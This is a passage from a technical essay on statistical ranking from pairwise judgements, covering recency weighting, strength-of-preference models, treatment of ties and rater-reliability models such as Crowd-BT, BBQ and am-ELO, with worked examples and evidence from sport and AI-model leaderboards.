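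Decay is a poor remedy for this problem. In the simulation it would reduce D's distorting effect on the other three models, but D's own score would still depend entirely on old results. Weighting by the type of question is better. Suppose 1% of 1,000 old judgements concern Russian prompts and the current share is 15.7%. Giving each Russian judgement a weight of 15.7 and each of the others 0.85 reproduces the current mix and uses all the old data. The scores become less precise, because ten judgements now carry 15.7% of the total weight and the effective sample size falls to about 310. If the old data contain no Russian prompts, new judgements are needed.

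LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised to mark retired models clearly, but did not address the argument about ageing comparisons. When LMArena later published its ranking code, the announcement did not mention giving older comparisons less weight.

### What recency weighting can cost

When the items are fixed, the main drawback of discounting older judgements is that it wastes good data. With a half-life of 6 months, three years of judgements collected at a steady rate give only about as much precision as 17 months of unweighted ones. Standard errors are about 46% larger than if all three years had equal weight. If the questions haven't changed either, discounting has no benefit. On Chatbot Arena, 70% of the votes that Chen and colleagues examined were between two fixed models. An analyst worried about silent updates could discount only the other 30%, where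 at least one name might refer to a changing model.

Discounting can also weaken the links between groups of items. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated seven models with known ratings and varied which pairs could be compared. The fit recovered the true order when all pairs were allowed, but ranked the bottom four models incorrectly when there were few links. A fixed cut-off can leave few links because it gives every older judgement a weight of zero.

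Decay never removes a link between groups of items, but a penalty in the fit can gradually overwhelm it. Suppose the only link between two groups is 20 judgements comparing one item from each, and the item from the first group won 15. With half a notional win added to each side, that item leads by 180 points. After 30 months, at a half-life of 6 months, each judgement has a weight of 1/32, and adding the same half wins gives a lead of only 68 points, although no new judgements have been made. Keeping a few old items in circulation prevents this, and those items can also serve as references for changes in standards.

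Short half-lives also make ranks unstable. If decay leaves an effective sample size of 50 for a pair of equal items, the gap between them has a standard error of about 49 points, so they will keep changing places as new judgements arrive. Readers of the leaderboard could easily mistake this for an improvement in one of them. The total effective sample size can hide the problem, because a popular item may have plenty of recent judgements and a rarely shown one almost none. Calculating the effective sample size separately for each item is safer.

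## Using how strongly one item was preferred

A plain Bradley-Terry fit counts two narrow wins the same as two decisive wins, although the decisive ones suggest a larger difference. To keep that information, an analyst has to ask raters how strong each preference was.

In the ten-judgement example, raters call each preference slight, clear or strong. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos, uses a slider, which allows finer steps. Raters can also score the two items separately, and the analyst subtracts one score from the other. Kargi and Salinas did this by having AI models grade each item from 1 to 10 on six criteria, then averaging the differences. Subtraction removes a judge's general harshness, but a judge who spreads scores widely still produces larger differences than one who keeps them close together.

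### How much strength can add

The possible gain from recording strength of preference depends on how evenly matched the items are. Suppose a rater perceives the true difference in scores plus the logistic noise that the Bradley-Terry model implies, and reports the perceived difference exactly. On the raw score scale, each report provides information of 1/3, where information means one over the squared standard error. Recording only the winner provides P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a given item wins, and this is 1/4 for two equal items. For equal items, perfectly reported strength therefore adds as much information as collecting a third more judgements.

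For items 400 points apart, P(1 − P) falls to 0.083, and recording strength is worth as much as collecting four times as many judgements, because the winner is easy to predict and most of the information is in the margin. Strength therefore helps most with lopsided pairs and least with the close contests that usually decide the top of a ranking. For evenly matched items, the gain disappears if a graded question takes a third longer to answer than a binary one. These figures are upper limits because raters report strength imperfectly.

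### Four ways to use it

The simplest method weights each judgement in the fit by its strength, with 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. Each judgement is still a full win for the preferred item, but one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. This makes sense if strong preferences are more reliable, or if they matter more to the ranking's users.

Fractional outcomes keep every weight at 1 and replace the win itself with a number y between 0 and 1. Each judgement of i against j contributes

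y × ln P(i beats j) + (1 − y) × ln P(j beats i)

A slight preference with y = 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a win for the winner and 0.4 for the loser. It is natural to interpret y as the chance that another rater shown the same two items would pick the same winner.

An ordered-category model leaves the value of each option open and estimates it. It assumes that the rater perceives the score difference d = s_i − s_j plus noise, and picks an option according to which thresholds the perceived difference passes. Writing L(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the chances for preferences in favour of i are

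- strong: L(d − c2)
- clear: L(d − c1) − L(d − c2)
- slight: L(d) − L(d − c1)

Swapping the sign of d gives the chances for j. The three lines add up to L(d), the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance, so the model gives the same chance of winning as the plain one and also predicts how strong the preference will be. The analyst fits c1 and c2 together with the scores. The main assumption is that all raters have the same thresholds.

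Szczecinski (2020), in *G-Elo*, applied the same idea to sport. He grouped goal or point differences into ordered categories, defined a probability model for them and derived a running update almost as simple as Elo's. Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, instead redefined a win by creating a separate rating for each value of the margin, so that a team might "win" only if it finishes at least ten points ahead. This requires no assumption about how the margins are spaced, but it needs enough results on both sides of every threshold, and human judgements may include too few at the top of the scale.

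Least squares treats strength as a measurement. Let m be the strength with a plus sign if i won and a minus sign if j did. The analyst minimises

sum over judgements of (m − (s_i − s_j))²

The best-fitting scores predict each item's total margin exactly, just as the Bradley-Terry fit matches total wins. They are found by solving a set of linear equations, and an unbeaten item gets a finite score as long as comparisons link it to the rest. But the method assumes that the options are evenly spaced, so that moving from slight to clear means as much as moving from clear to strong.

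### The same ten judgements, five answers

In the ten judgements, A has four slight wins and two strong ones, while B has two slight wins and two clear ones. With weights of 1 for a slight win, 2 for a clear win and 3 for a strong win, A's total is 10 and B's is 6, so A leads by 400 log10(10/6) = 89 points.

With fractional outcomes, suppose the winner gets 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95 of a point, depending on the strength of preference, and the loser gets the rest. A receives 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.95 = 4.3 from its wins and 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 from its losses. Its total is 5.5 over 10 comparisons, a mean of 0.55, so A leads by 400 log10(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35 points.

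| Method | A's lead | Standard error | Lead divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wins | 70 points | 112 | 0.6 |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 89 points | 127 | 0.7 |
| Fractions 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 | 35 points | 58 | 0.6 |
| Ordered categories | 56 points | 99 | 0.6 |
| Least squares | 0.4 steps of strength | 0.58 | 0.7 |

Weights and fractions give such different gaps because a weight sets how much a judgement counts, while a fraction describes how large the difference between the items is. With weights, a slight preference is a full win that counts once. With fractions, it is close to a tie, and most of A's wins are slight, so the gap shrinks towards zero. If A wins all ten judgements slightly, it has no finite score under weights because it is unbeaten. Under fractions it leads by exactly 70 points, and a thousand more slight wins would make that lead more certain but no larger.

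The last column matters more than the size of the gap. A's lead is well under one standard error by every method, so knowing the strengths of preference has not made the order clearer. The standard error for the fractions comes from the observed spread of the ten values. Ordinary software would treat each fraction as the average of many coin tosses and report a standard error of 110.

The ordered fit puts the boundary between "slight" and "clear" at a perceived lead of about 243 points, and between "clear" and "strong" at about 384. Only four preferences were stronger than "slight", so these thresholds are little more than guesses. With a few thousand judgements the model would estimate them well, which is its advantage over choosing values like 1, 2, 3 or 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 by hand.

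Accounting for strength can also reverse the majority's preference. If A wins six judgements slightly and B wins four strongly, A leads by 70 points when only wins are counted. B leads by 120 points with weights and by 85 with fractions, and the other two methods also put B first. Which result is better depends on the ranking's purpose. A company that wants the answer most customers would pick should follow the majority, but one that wants to avoid answers people strongly dislike has a reason to prefer B.

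### Evidence from sport

Sport is convenient for testing these methods because winning margins are recorded and the ratings can be checked against later matches. In *Extension of the Elo rating system to margin of victory*, Kovalchik (2020) proposed four versions of Elo that use the margin: linear, joint additive, multiplicative and logistic. She applied them to men's professional tennis, using several definitions of the margin, and to a simulation in which the true ratings were known.

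The multiplicative version is the running counterpart of weighting by strength. The documentation of her software, *Multiplicative MOV Elo Ratings*, gives the update as

new rating = old rating + K × (1 + margin / σ)^α × (result − expected result)

where σ sets the unit of the margin and α controls how fast its influence grows. With α at 1, a margin of one σ doubles the update and a margin of two σ triples it.

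The joint additive version predicts the margin and the winner separately, and corrects the rating for both errors:

new rating = old rating + K1 × (margin − expected margin) + K2 × (result − expected result)

The expected margin is the rating difference divided by a constant. A player who wins by less than this margin can still lose points. Suppose a player is rated 200 points above the opponent, the constant is 50, K1 is 4 and K2 is 20 (all invented figures). The player is expected to win by four games. If the player wins by only one, they lose 4 × 3 = 12 points for the margin and gain about 5 for the victory, so their rating drops by about 7.

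Every version that used statistics from within sets predicted matches better than standard Elo. In the simulation, though, only the joint additive version produced unbiased ratings with a stable variance. A rating method can therefore predict winners better while producing less reliable scores, which matters to anyone who interprets the gaps between scores on a leaderboard as well as the order.

Her choice of margin also mattered. *Player Ratings Tables Go Live!* (2019), a post on her website, compares five margins on men's tour results from 2016 to 2018, using the same kind of logarithmic penalty that can select a half-life. All but the difference in sets won beat standard Elo. That difference adds very little to the fact of winning, so including it counted the same information twice and made the ratings overconfident. Games won did well at most levels of tournament. The gains came mainly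 from the middle and upper tiers, and all methods did poorly at the lowest. A question about strength of preference could fail as the difference in sets did if raters choose the same option nearly every time.

Tennis Abstract's *Rethinking Match Results as Probabilities* reports many attempts over the years to include the margin of victory, none of which consistently improved predictions. It gives the example of the 2019 Wimbledon final, which Novak Djokovic won with only 48.3% of the points because he took the important ones. A fractional outcome based on points would have credited him with less than half a win. Human judgements have a similar problem when a rater chooses the winner on one basis and reports the strength of preference on another, as can happen when an answer is worse in most respects but correct.

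*Beyond Winning* (2025) updates the ratings of professional basketball teams based on the difference between the actual margin and the margin the ratings predicted, and claims better results than existing systems. Like the joint additive model, it treats a margin as informative only relative to the expected margin.

### Favourites who win by a lot

Weighting by margin has a specific flaw. Strong teams tend to win by more than weak ones do, so their wins receive larger weights than their losses, and their ratings climb even when they are already correct. Neil Paine, who built ice-hockey ratings for the news site FiveThirtyEight, dealt with this in two steps. A logarithm first damps large margins:

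margin multiplier = 0.6686 × ln(goal difference) + 0.8048

A five-goal win then moves the ratings 2.3 times as far as a one-goal win, instead of five times. A second factor reduces the reward for favourites:

correction = 2.05 / (2.05 + 0.001 × the winner's rating lead)

For a favourite with a 200-point lead the correction is 0.91. For an underdog that wins from 200 points behind, it is 1.11.

The reason for this form is clearer in Morse, in *Autocorrelation in Elo ratings*. If a team's rating is right, its average change after a game should be zero, since an expected rise would mean that the rating was too low to begin with. Standard Elo has this property. With a margin multiplier, the average change becomes

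K × P(1 − P) × (average multiplier when the team wins − average multiplier when it loses)

Morse estimated the two averages from 18 seasons of American football, where FiveThirtyEight used the multiplier ln(margin + 1). For a team with a rating lead of x points, the average multiplier was roughly 2.2 + x/1000 after a win and 2.2 − x/1000 after a loss. With K at 20, a team with a 200-point lead would therefore gain about 1.5 rating points per game on average, even if its rating was already correct. Multiplying each update by 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.001 × the winner's rating lead) makes the two averages equal and removes this drift. Morse reached this formula only by ignoring a leftover factor of P / (1 − P). That factor disappears if one includes the chances of winning and losing when averaging the margins, so his explanation is sounder than he thought.

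The same bias affects human judgements in a full weighted fit. Suppose raters prefer the better of two items 75% of the time, with an average strength of 2 when they do and 1.5 when they prefer the other. The unweighted fit gives a gap of 191 points. The weighted odds are 3 × 2/1.5 = 4, so the weighted fit gives 241. Weighting doesn't change the order of these two items, but in a larger set it stretches some gaps more than others, which can change the order of items that faced different opponents. An analyst can correct for this by dividing each weight by the average strength expected for that winner at that gap, as the sports formulas in effect do. The ordered-category model doesn't need this correction, because it already predicts that better items will win more strongly.

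Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, studied pairwise comparisons that come with a magnitude. They found that many common methods of fitting scores to such data do not approach the best possible ranking as the data grow without limit, even when there is little noise. They propose combining the judgements first, for instance by averaging the strengths for each pair of items, and then fitting scores to the combined values with a suitable loss. The plain Bradley-Terry fit avoids the problem if its model is true, but a fit weighted by strength no longer maximises the likelihood of any model and has no such guarantee.

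### When raters use the scale differently

One person's "strong" preference may be another's "slight" one, whereas a goal counts the same for every team. Asking raters how strong a preference was therefore brings back one of the calibration problems of scoring, which is that some raters use the extremes of a scale far more than others. Duchi and colleagues cite a long line of psychological work showing that people assign numbers to objects inconsistently but are good at relative judgements.

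In the ten judgements, R1 always answers "slight", while the average strength is 1.75 for R2 and 2.5 for R3. If the three strengths get weights of 1, 2 and 3, R3's two judgements have a total weight of 5 and R1's four have a total of 4. All three raters compared the same two items, so nothing suggests that R3 is more perceptive.

One remedy divides each rater's strengths by that rater's own average. Every rater's judgements then have an average weight of 1. A's total becomes 6.49 and B's 3.51, which raises A's lead from 89 points to 106, and the effective sample size rises from 8.0 to 9.1. The method has two weaknesses:

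- A rater who happened to receive very unequal pairs has good reason to answer "strong" often, and dividing by the average removes a real difference. The comparison between raters is fair only if they saw similar pairs, so it helps to show everyone a shared set.
- A rater's average is unreliable after a few judgements. Adding notional judgements at the overall average steadies it. With five of them at 1.6, R3's divisor falls from 2.5 to 1.86.

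A more flexible version of the ordered-category model gives each rater separate thresholds. It can represent a rater who uses only the middle of the scale, but it adds two parameters per rater here, and more on a finer scale, so it needs dozens of judgements from each person.

Capping limits how much extreme answers can distort the result. If "strong" counts as 2 instead of 3, A's lead falls from 89 points to 50. The 89-point lead depends on two answers. If R2 and R3 had called their preferences for A slight instead of strong, the weights would have been tied at 6 each. Sliders need a cap even more, because one rater who drags the handle to 100 counts as much as ten who stop at 10. Paine's logarithm is a gentler alternative that keeps some difference between large margins.

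To check whether strength is informative before using it, the analyst shows some pairs to the same rater again after a delay, with the left and right positions swapped, and counts how often the rater picks the same winner. If raters repeat 90% of their strong preferences and 60% of their slight ones, strength is informative. If they repeat 75% of both, weighting by strength would only add noise. About 80 repeats at each level of strength are enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence.

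Repeating the test with a second rater instead of the first gives the fractions to use as outcomes. If the second rater agrees with 62% of the first rater's slight preferences, a slight win should count as 0.62. This is a much stronger basis than choosing 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 by intuition.

Kargi and Salinas used this kind of calibration. Each of their eight AI judges compared about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models, and they converted each score difference x into a fractional outcome of 1 / (1 + exp(−βx)). They chose β so that these outcomes matched human votes on the same pairs, leaving out votes on the model they were about to rate. For one judge β was 0.50, so a one-point lead on the ten-point scale meant a 62% chance that a human would agree, and a four-point lead meant an 88% chance. Among pairs where both the judge and the human picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time when the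 score difference was very small and 85% of the time when it exceeded four points.

Replacing wins with these fractions cut the average error of the models' ratings, measured against ratings from human votes, from 45.9 points to 17.9. The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations changing by between −0.011 and +0.012. The fractions mainly corrected the gaps between ratings, which had been too large because the AI judges favoured strong models more consistently than people do. A ranking built from human votes doesn't need this correction, because those votes define the scale that Kargi and Salinas were trying to match. Their result is therefore good evidence for calibrating AI judges, but much weaker evidence for asking people how strongly they prefer an item.

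A small experiment can show whether using strength of preference helps with human raters. Half of the raters, chosen at random, answer a binary question and the other half answer a graded one, with both groups spending the same total time. The experimenter then uses each group's scores to predict which item a third group of raters will choose. Comparing the groups over equal time, instead of equal numbers of judgements, accounts for any extra effort the graded format requires. Because the third group gives binary answers, differences in how raters use a scale don't affect the choices being predicted. The same question arises in training reward models, where developers use strength of preference through margin terms and scaled losses.

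### Ties as zero strength

A tie has a preference strength of zero, and the four methods handle it differently. Weighting judgements by strength gives a tie zero weight, so it has no effect on the scores. Converting strength to a fraction of a win makes a tie 0.5, which pulls the two items' scores together. Least squares also pulls them together, because it treats a tie as a measured difference of zero. The ordered-category model puts ties in a middle band and estimates the band's width from how often ties occur.

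The right way to treat a tie depends on whether it indicates that the two items are equally good. Tang and colleagues doubted that it does for AI models. In their three sets of Arena votes, covering 55 text models, 13 search agents and 17 models that read images, between 30% and 40% of votes were ties. They ran Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a running Bradley-Terry update twice each, once as usual and once without changing any rating after a tie. Both versions still had to predict ties as well as wins and losses, and they predicted a tie whenever the two models' predicted chances of winning were close enough.

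Skipping the updates improved accuracy in nearly all of the twelve combinations of system and dataset, though the gains were small. Elo improved most, by a relative 3.0% on average, followed by Bradley-Terry (1.1%), Glicko-2 (0.7%) and TrueSkill (0.5%). On the search agents, Elo's accuracy over the three possible outcomes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Removing the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains did not come simply from using fewer votes. Predictions of draws also improved at every threshold Tang and colleagues used for calling a draw.

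Part of the effect is only that the gaps between ratings widen when draws no longer shrink them. But accuracy on decisive votes, which depends only on which model has the higher rating, also rose by a median of 0.7%, so draws had slightly disturbed the order. Draws may disturb the order less in a full fit than in running updates, where each draw immediately changes the current ratings. Leaving out the undecided votes barely changed Chen and colleagues' full-fit ratings.

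To find out what draws indicate, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the users' queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. How close the two models' ratings were barely mattered. In the tenth of votes with the most unequal models, a draw was still 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely as elsewhere. The probability model behind the half-win rule implies a much steeper fall, from a 50% chance of a tie between equally rated models to 37% at a gap of 200 points, a ratio of 0.73.

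Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw reflects the query more than the models. When a question is easy, both models answer it correctly, and the rater has no reason to prefer either answer. This explanation is plausible but not established, because an AI model graded the queries and only the extreme grades stood out. The strength of a preference probably also depends on the query. Decisive votes were more common on the most subjective queries, and they suggest that creative tasks provoke stronger reactions. A strong preference between two poems may therefore reflect the task as much as the quality of either poem.

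Discarding every tie would still remove useful information. If A wins 6 of 100 judgements, loses 2 and ties 92, the decisive votes alone put A 191 points ahead, while counting ties as half-wins puts it 14 ahead. The 191-point lead describes only the few judgements in which people had a preference, and the 14-point lead describes how much the choice of item matters overall. An ordered-category model can account for both if its middle band is wider for easy questions. Ties on easy questions then barely change the scores, while ties on hard questions pull them closer together.

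## Estimating how reliable each rater is

Some raters study both items carefully, some click at random, and a few misread the question and pick the worse item every time. Giving careless raters' judgements less weight would limit the damage. An analyst can identify these raters by mixing in questions with known answers, or from the judgements alone. A careless rater will often contradict the ranking that everyone else's judgements support, so a model can estimate the item scores and each rater's reliability together.

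### Guessing models and sensitivity models

These models represent raters' errors differently. In a guessing model, a rater usually judges as the Bradley-Terry model predicts but sometimes guesses or gives the opposite answer. In a sensitivity model, a rater always tries to judge correctly but may have trouble telling the items apart.

The best-known guessing model is Crowd-BT, by Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. Let p be the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance that item i beats item j. A rater with reliability η then picks i with probability

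η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

so with probability 1 − η the rater reports the opposite of what the model would otherwise produce. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model called BBQ, in which the rater tosses a coin instead. With reliability q, the chance of picking i is

q × p + (1 − q) × 1/2

Setting η = (1 + q)/2 makes the two formulas identical. A rater who guesses on 20% of judgements (q = 0.8) is indistinguishable from one who flips 10% of them (η = 0.9), because half of all guesses match the answer the rater would have given.

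The two models therefore have the same likelihood, but they can produce different rankings. BBQ keeps q between 0 and 1, which corresponds to η between 0.5 and 1, so the most it can do with an unreliable rater is ignore their votes. Crowd-BT allows η below 0.5, where a rater's vote for one item counts as evidence for the other. The models also use different fitting algorithms and different priors, which are assumptions about likely parameter values made before seeing the data.

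Sensitivity models start from perception. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, assume that rater k perceives each item's score plus random noise divided by γ_k, and picks the item that seems better. With a suitable noise distribution this gives the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater k picks i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k × (s_i − s_j)))

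A rater with γ = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with γ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative γ tends to pick the worse item. Liu and colleagues use the same formula in their am-ELO method. They took it from the theory of exams, where some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, in a method called BoRaEM, with reliabilities between −1 and 1.

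The two families differ most on pairs whose scores are far apart. The table compares a guessing rater with q = 0.8 and a sensitivity rater with γ = 0.776, who pick the better item equally often when the raw scores differ by 1.

| Gap in raw score | Fully reliable rater | Guessing model | Sensitivity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (174 points) | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 (347 points) | 88% | 80% | 83% |
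| 5 (869 points) | 99.3% | 89.5% | 98.0% |
| 10 (1,737 points) | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 99.96% |

The guessing rater's accuracy never exceeds 90%, however obvious the answer, while the sensitivity rater's approaches 100%. If a rater picks the wrong item at a gap of 10, the estimate of q barely changes, because the guessing model assigns that error a 10% chance. The sensitivity model assigns it a 0.04% chance, so the same error lowers the estimate of γ sharply. Guessing models therefore suit raters who misclick or lose attention, and sensitivity models suit raters who struggle only with close pairs. An analyst can check which applies by looking at the error rate on the most lopsided pairs. If it levels off at several percent instead of falling towards zero, raters are probably guessing.

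The choice may matter little in practice. On two datasets with known answers, Shejole and colleagues found that Crowd-BT and BoRaEM differed in accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

### BBQ's alternating fit

Estimating reliability involves a circular problem. The analyst needs the scores to judge the raters, and needs to know which raters to trust to estimate the scores. BBQ starts with provisional values for both and improves them in turn:

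1. Choose a starting score for each item and a starting q for each rater.
2. Calculate a credence for each judgement, meaning the probability that the rater really judged and did not guess. If the current scores gave the chosen item a chance p, the credence is q × p / (q × p + (1 − q)/2).
3. Update each rater's q to (sum of the rater's credences + α − 1) / (number of the rater's judgements + α + β − 2). The constants α and β belong to the prior. Aczel and colleagues set them to 10 and 2, which adds ten notional judgements per rater, nine of them genuine.
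4. Update each item's strength with Zermelo's method, counting each judgement by its credence. The new strength is (sum of credences of the item's wins + a − 1) / (sum of credence/(π_i + π_j) over its judgements + b). The constants a and b, set to 5 and 0.1, are the prior on strengths.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scores settle.

This is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for problems with a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable is whether the rater guessed. No pass can make the fit worse, and there is no step size to tune. But adding reliabilities can give the likelihood several peaks, and the algorithm can stop at one that isn't the highest.

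Suppose a rater has q = 0.8 and chooses an item that the current scores gave a 90% chance. The credence is 0.72/0.82 = 0.88. If the rater chooses the other item, which had a 10% chance, the credence is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, so the unexpected vote counts about half as much as the expected one. Step 3 then averages the credences, so a rater who keeps choosing the expected item gets a higher reliability estimate, and all of that rater's votes count for more in the next pass.

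The estimated reliability measures how much a rater agrees with the others, so raters who agree with the consensus get more influence. Agreement is the same as skill only if the consensus is right. If most raters mistake length for quality, those who don't will lose influence, and the ranking will favour length even more.

### Why the whole ranking can reverse

In a sensitivity model, the probability of each judgement depends only on the product of γ_k and the score difference. Doubling every score and halving every reliability therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does reversing the signs of all scores and reliabilities together. If six raters usually prefer A and four usually prefer B, the judgements are equally probable whether A is better and the four usually choose the worse item, or B is better and the six do. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, because reversing the sign of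 every score and replacing each η by 1 − η leaves its likelihood unchanged.

Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they ran their fit from five random starting points without any constraint. Two runs ended with one order and three with its exact reverse. They fix this by dividing all the reliabilities by their sum after each step, so that the total is 1. In a reversed solution the sum is usually negative, so the division restores the signs.

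They justify this by assuming that most annotators work responsibly. But the constraint applies to total reliability, not the number of raters. If three raters have reliabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, the sum is −0.5, and dividing by it to make the reliabilities sum to 1 gives −1, −1 and 3. The ranking then follows the one very consistent rater against the two moderate ones. The constraint also widens the gaps between scores. With 42 raters, the average reliability is 1/42, so an analyst has to divide the gaps by 42 to see how an average rater perceives them.

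Other models, such as BBQ, forbid negative reliabilities. BBQ's prior also assumes that raters are mostly reliable. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, also forbid negative values, in a sensitivity model whose judges are AI models. They argue that such judges rarely give deliberately reversed answers, but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. They fix the scale by making the logarithms of the reliabilities add up to zero. Even without negative values, the ranking still depends on the majority, so if raters mostly prefer the worse item, the fitted model will rank it first.

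Simulations by Jin and colleagues show both the benefit and the danger of allowing negative reliabilities. A third of the simulated raters deliberately preferred the worse item, and one group of raters was 20 times as sensitive as the other. The measure of success was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When each rater judged 80% of all pairs, the plain fit reached a tau of 0.57, while Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous model both reached 0.93. When each rater judged only 20%, the two models averaged 0.71, with a spread between runs of 0.36 to 0.38. The spread was only about 0.05 without the adversarial raters, so some runs with them probably ended with the ranking upside down.

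### Reliability in the ten-judgement example

In the ten-judgement example, R1 chose A three times and B once, R2 split 2–2 and R3 split 1–1. Suppose an earlier test of these raters suggested weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The totals are

A: 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 4.2
B: 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2

and A leads by 400 log10(4.2/2.2) = 112 points, up from 70 with equal weights. The effective sample size falls to 8.1 and the standard error rises to 129 points, so the larger lead is still smaller than its error.

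Fixed weights are a shortcut rather than one of the fitted models. A weight limits how much a rater's votes count, but it doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose every rater guesses half the time and A wins 60% of the judgements. All weights are then equal and cancel out, so the weighted fit gives A a lead of 70 points. A guessing model with q = 0.5 accounts for the random votes that dilute A's advantage, and estimates that A wins 70% of the genuine judgements, a lead of 147 points.

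The fitted models' results on the ten judgements depend heavily on the prior. Without a prior, a guessing model sets the reliabilities of R2 and R3 to zero, because both split evenly, and estimates the lead from R1 alone. The best fit to R1's record gives a 75% chance that R1 picks A. A lead of 191 points with q = 1 and a lead of 400 points with q = 0.61 both produce that chance, so the data show only that the lead is at least 191 points.

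With BBQ's published priors, all three raters have an estimated reliability of about 0.90, and A leads by 39 points. The prior on reliability outweighs the two or four judgements from each rater, so the model hardly distinguishes between the raters. The prior on strengths has the same effect here as giving each item four extra wins, which pulls the scores together. Neither result is good evidence about the raters, because with only one pair of items, a rater who often guesses looks the same as one who finds the items nearly equal.

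### Raters with few votes

A rater's reliability is hard to estimate even from a few dozen judgements. Suppose the true q is 0.8 and the scores are already known. If the rater judges n pairs in which the better item has a chance p, they will pick it with frequency f = 1/2 + q(p − 1/2), and the standard error of the estimated q is about

√(f × (1 − f) / n) / (p − 1/2)

With 33 judgements on pairs where p is 0.9, this is 0.17, which is barely small enough to distinguish a good rater from one who guesses half the time. For the same number of judgements on close pairs, where p is 0.6, it is 0.86 and the estimate is useless. Close pairs matter most for the top of a ranking but provide almost no information about the raters, so it helps to give every rater a few clear-cut pairs as well.

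A prior guards against hasty conclusions about a rater, but it also makes the reliability estimate slow to change. For example, a rater who picks the higher-scored item only half the time, on pairs where the scores give that item a 90% chance of winning, is doing no better than chance. With BBQ's published prior and the scores held fixed, that rater's q is still 0.64 after 20 judgements and 0.35 after 100. Setting a minimum number of votes per rater is simpler, but it can discard most of the data and leave a ranking that reflects only the most active raters.

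Modelling differences between raters makes the ranking slightly less accurate when they are all equally good, but can improve it much more when they are not. In Jin and colleagues' simulations without adversarial raters, each rater again judged 20% of pairs. When all raters were equally sensitive, the plain fit reached a tau of 0.82 and the heterogeneous model 0.81. When one group of raters was 40 times as sensitive as the other, the plain fit reached 0.71 and the heterogeneous model 0.88.

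Shejole and colleagues tested how methods perform when each rater makes fewer judgements. They simulated 25,000 judgements and raised the number of raters from 500 to 8,000, so the average fell from 50 judgements per rater to about three. All methods performed worse, but Crowd-BT declined much faster than BoRaEM, so the choice of model and fitting method matters more when each rater makes few judgements.

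### Evidence for BBQ

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on several sets of human judgements. The most informative set comes from 112 people who compared pictures processed by 28 image-compression models and chose the one closer to the original. Fifty had passed tests of colour vision, contrast perception and display quality, and had completed training comparisons. The other 62 had not been screened this way. Each group supplied about 2,000 judgements.

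For each group, Aczel and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples of raters and counted how often each method ranked the right model first, with the official leaderboard of a 2024 compression competition as the reference. The plain fit here has the same prior on item strengths as BBQ but treats all raters alike.

| Raters | Plain fit | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 unscreened | 24% | 32% | 61% |
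| 50 screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| All 112 | 75% | 85% | 99.3% |

BBQ clearly helped with the unscreened raters, but screening helped far more. A plain fit to the screened group found the right winner almost every time, while BBQ on the unscreened group missed it in nearly four resamples out of ten. BBQ's advantage with the unscreened group was mostly in picking the winner. Over the whole ranking, its Kendall's tau with the leaderboard was 0.843, against 0.838 for Crowd-BT and 0.837 for the plain fit. The last row is the strongest argument for using BBQ when screening is impractical, because there BBQ did about as well with all the raters as with the screened raters alone.

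The size of the advantage warrants caution because Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells ranking and rater evaluation based on Bradley-Terry models and paid for the study. The paper discloses their employment and the funding. The comparison also used Google's implementation of Crowd-BT, which the paper describes as simplified, with its default settings.

A more serious doubt comes from the paper's own sensitivity tests, which indicate that modelling raters probably helps, but less than the table suggests. When Aczel and colleagues raised the constant a in the prior on strengths from 5 to 100, the plain fit, which doesn't model raters, found the right winner in at least 99.5% of resamples of all 112 raters, up from about 76%. Its tau over the whole ranking, however, fell from 0.92 to 0.90 or 0.91. They didn't report the same test for the unscreened group. On a smaller set of 1,531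 judgements, the stronger prior raised the plain fit's rate only from about 56% to 72%, while BBQ with its usual settings reached 77%.

Among unscreened raters, estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with how often a rater agreed with the final ranking. This is weak support for the method, because BBQ calculates reliability from that agreement.

BBQ does run faster, which matters when an analyst resamples raters. On a dataset of 105,220 judgements, Crowd-BT took about 15 minutes per resample, so a thousand resamples run one after another would take about ten days. BBQ took a few seconds per resample.

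### Evidence for am-ELO

Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on early votes from Chatbot Arena. The dataset has 33,000 conversations from about 13,000 network addresses, but they kept only annotators with at least 50 votes. That left 42 annotators and 4,321 votes on 20 models, about 13% of the data. The requirement is reasonable for estimating reliability, but it makes these methods a poor fit for a public website where most visitors vote only a few times.

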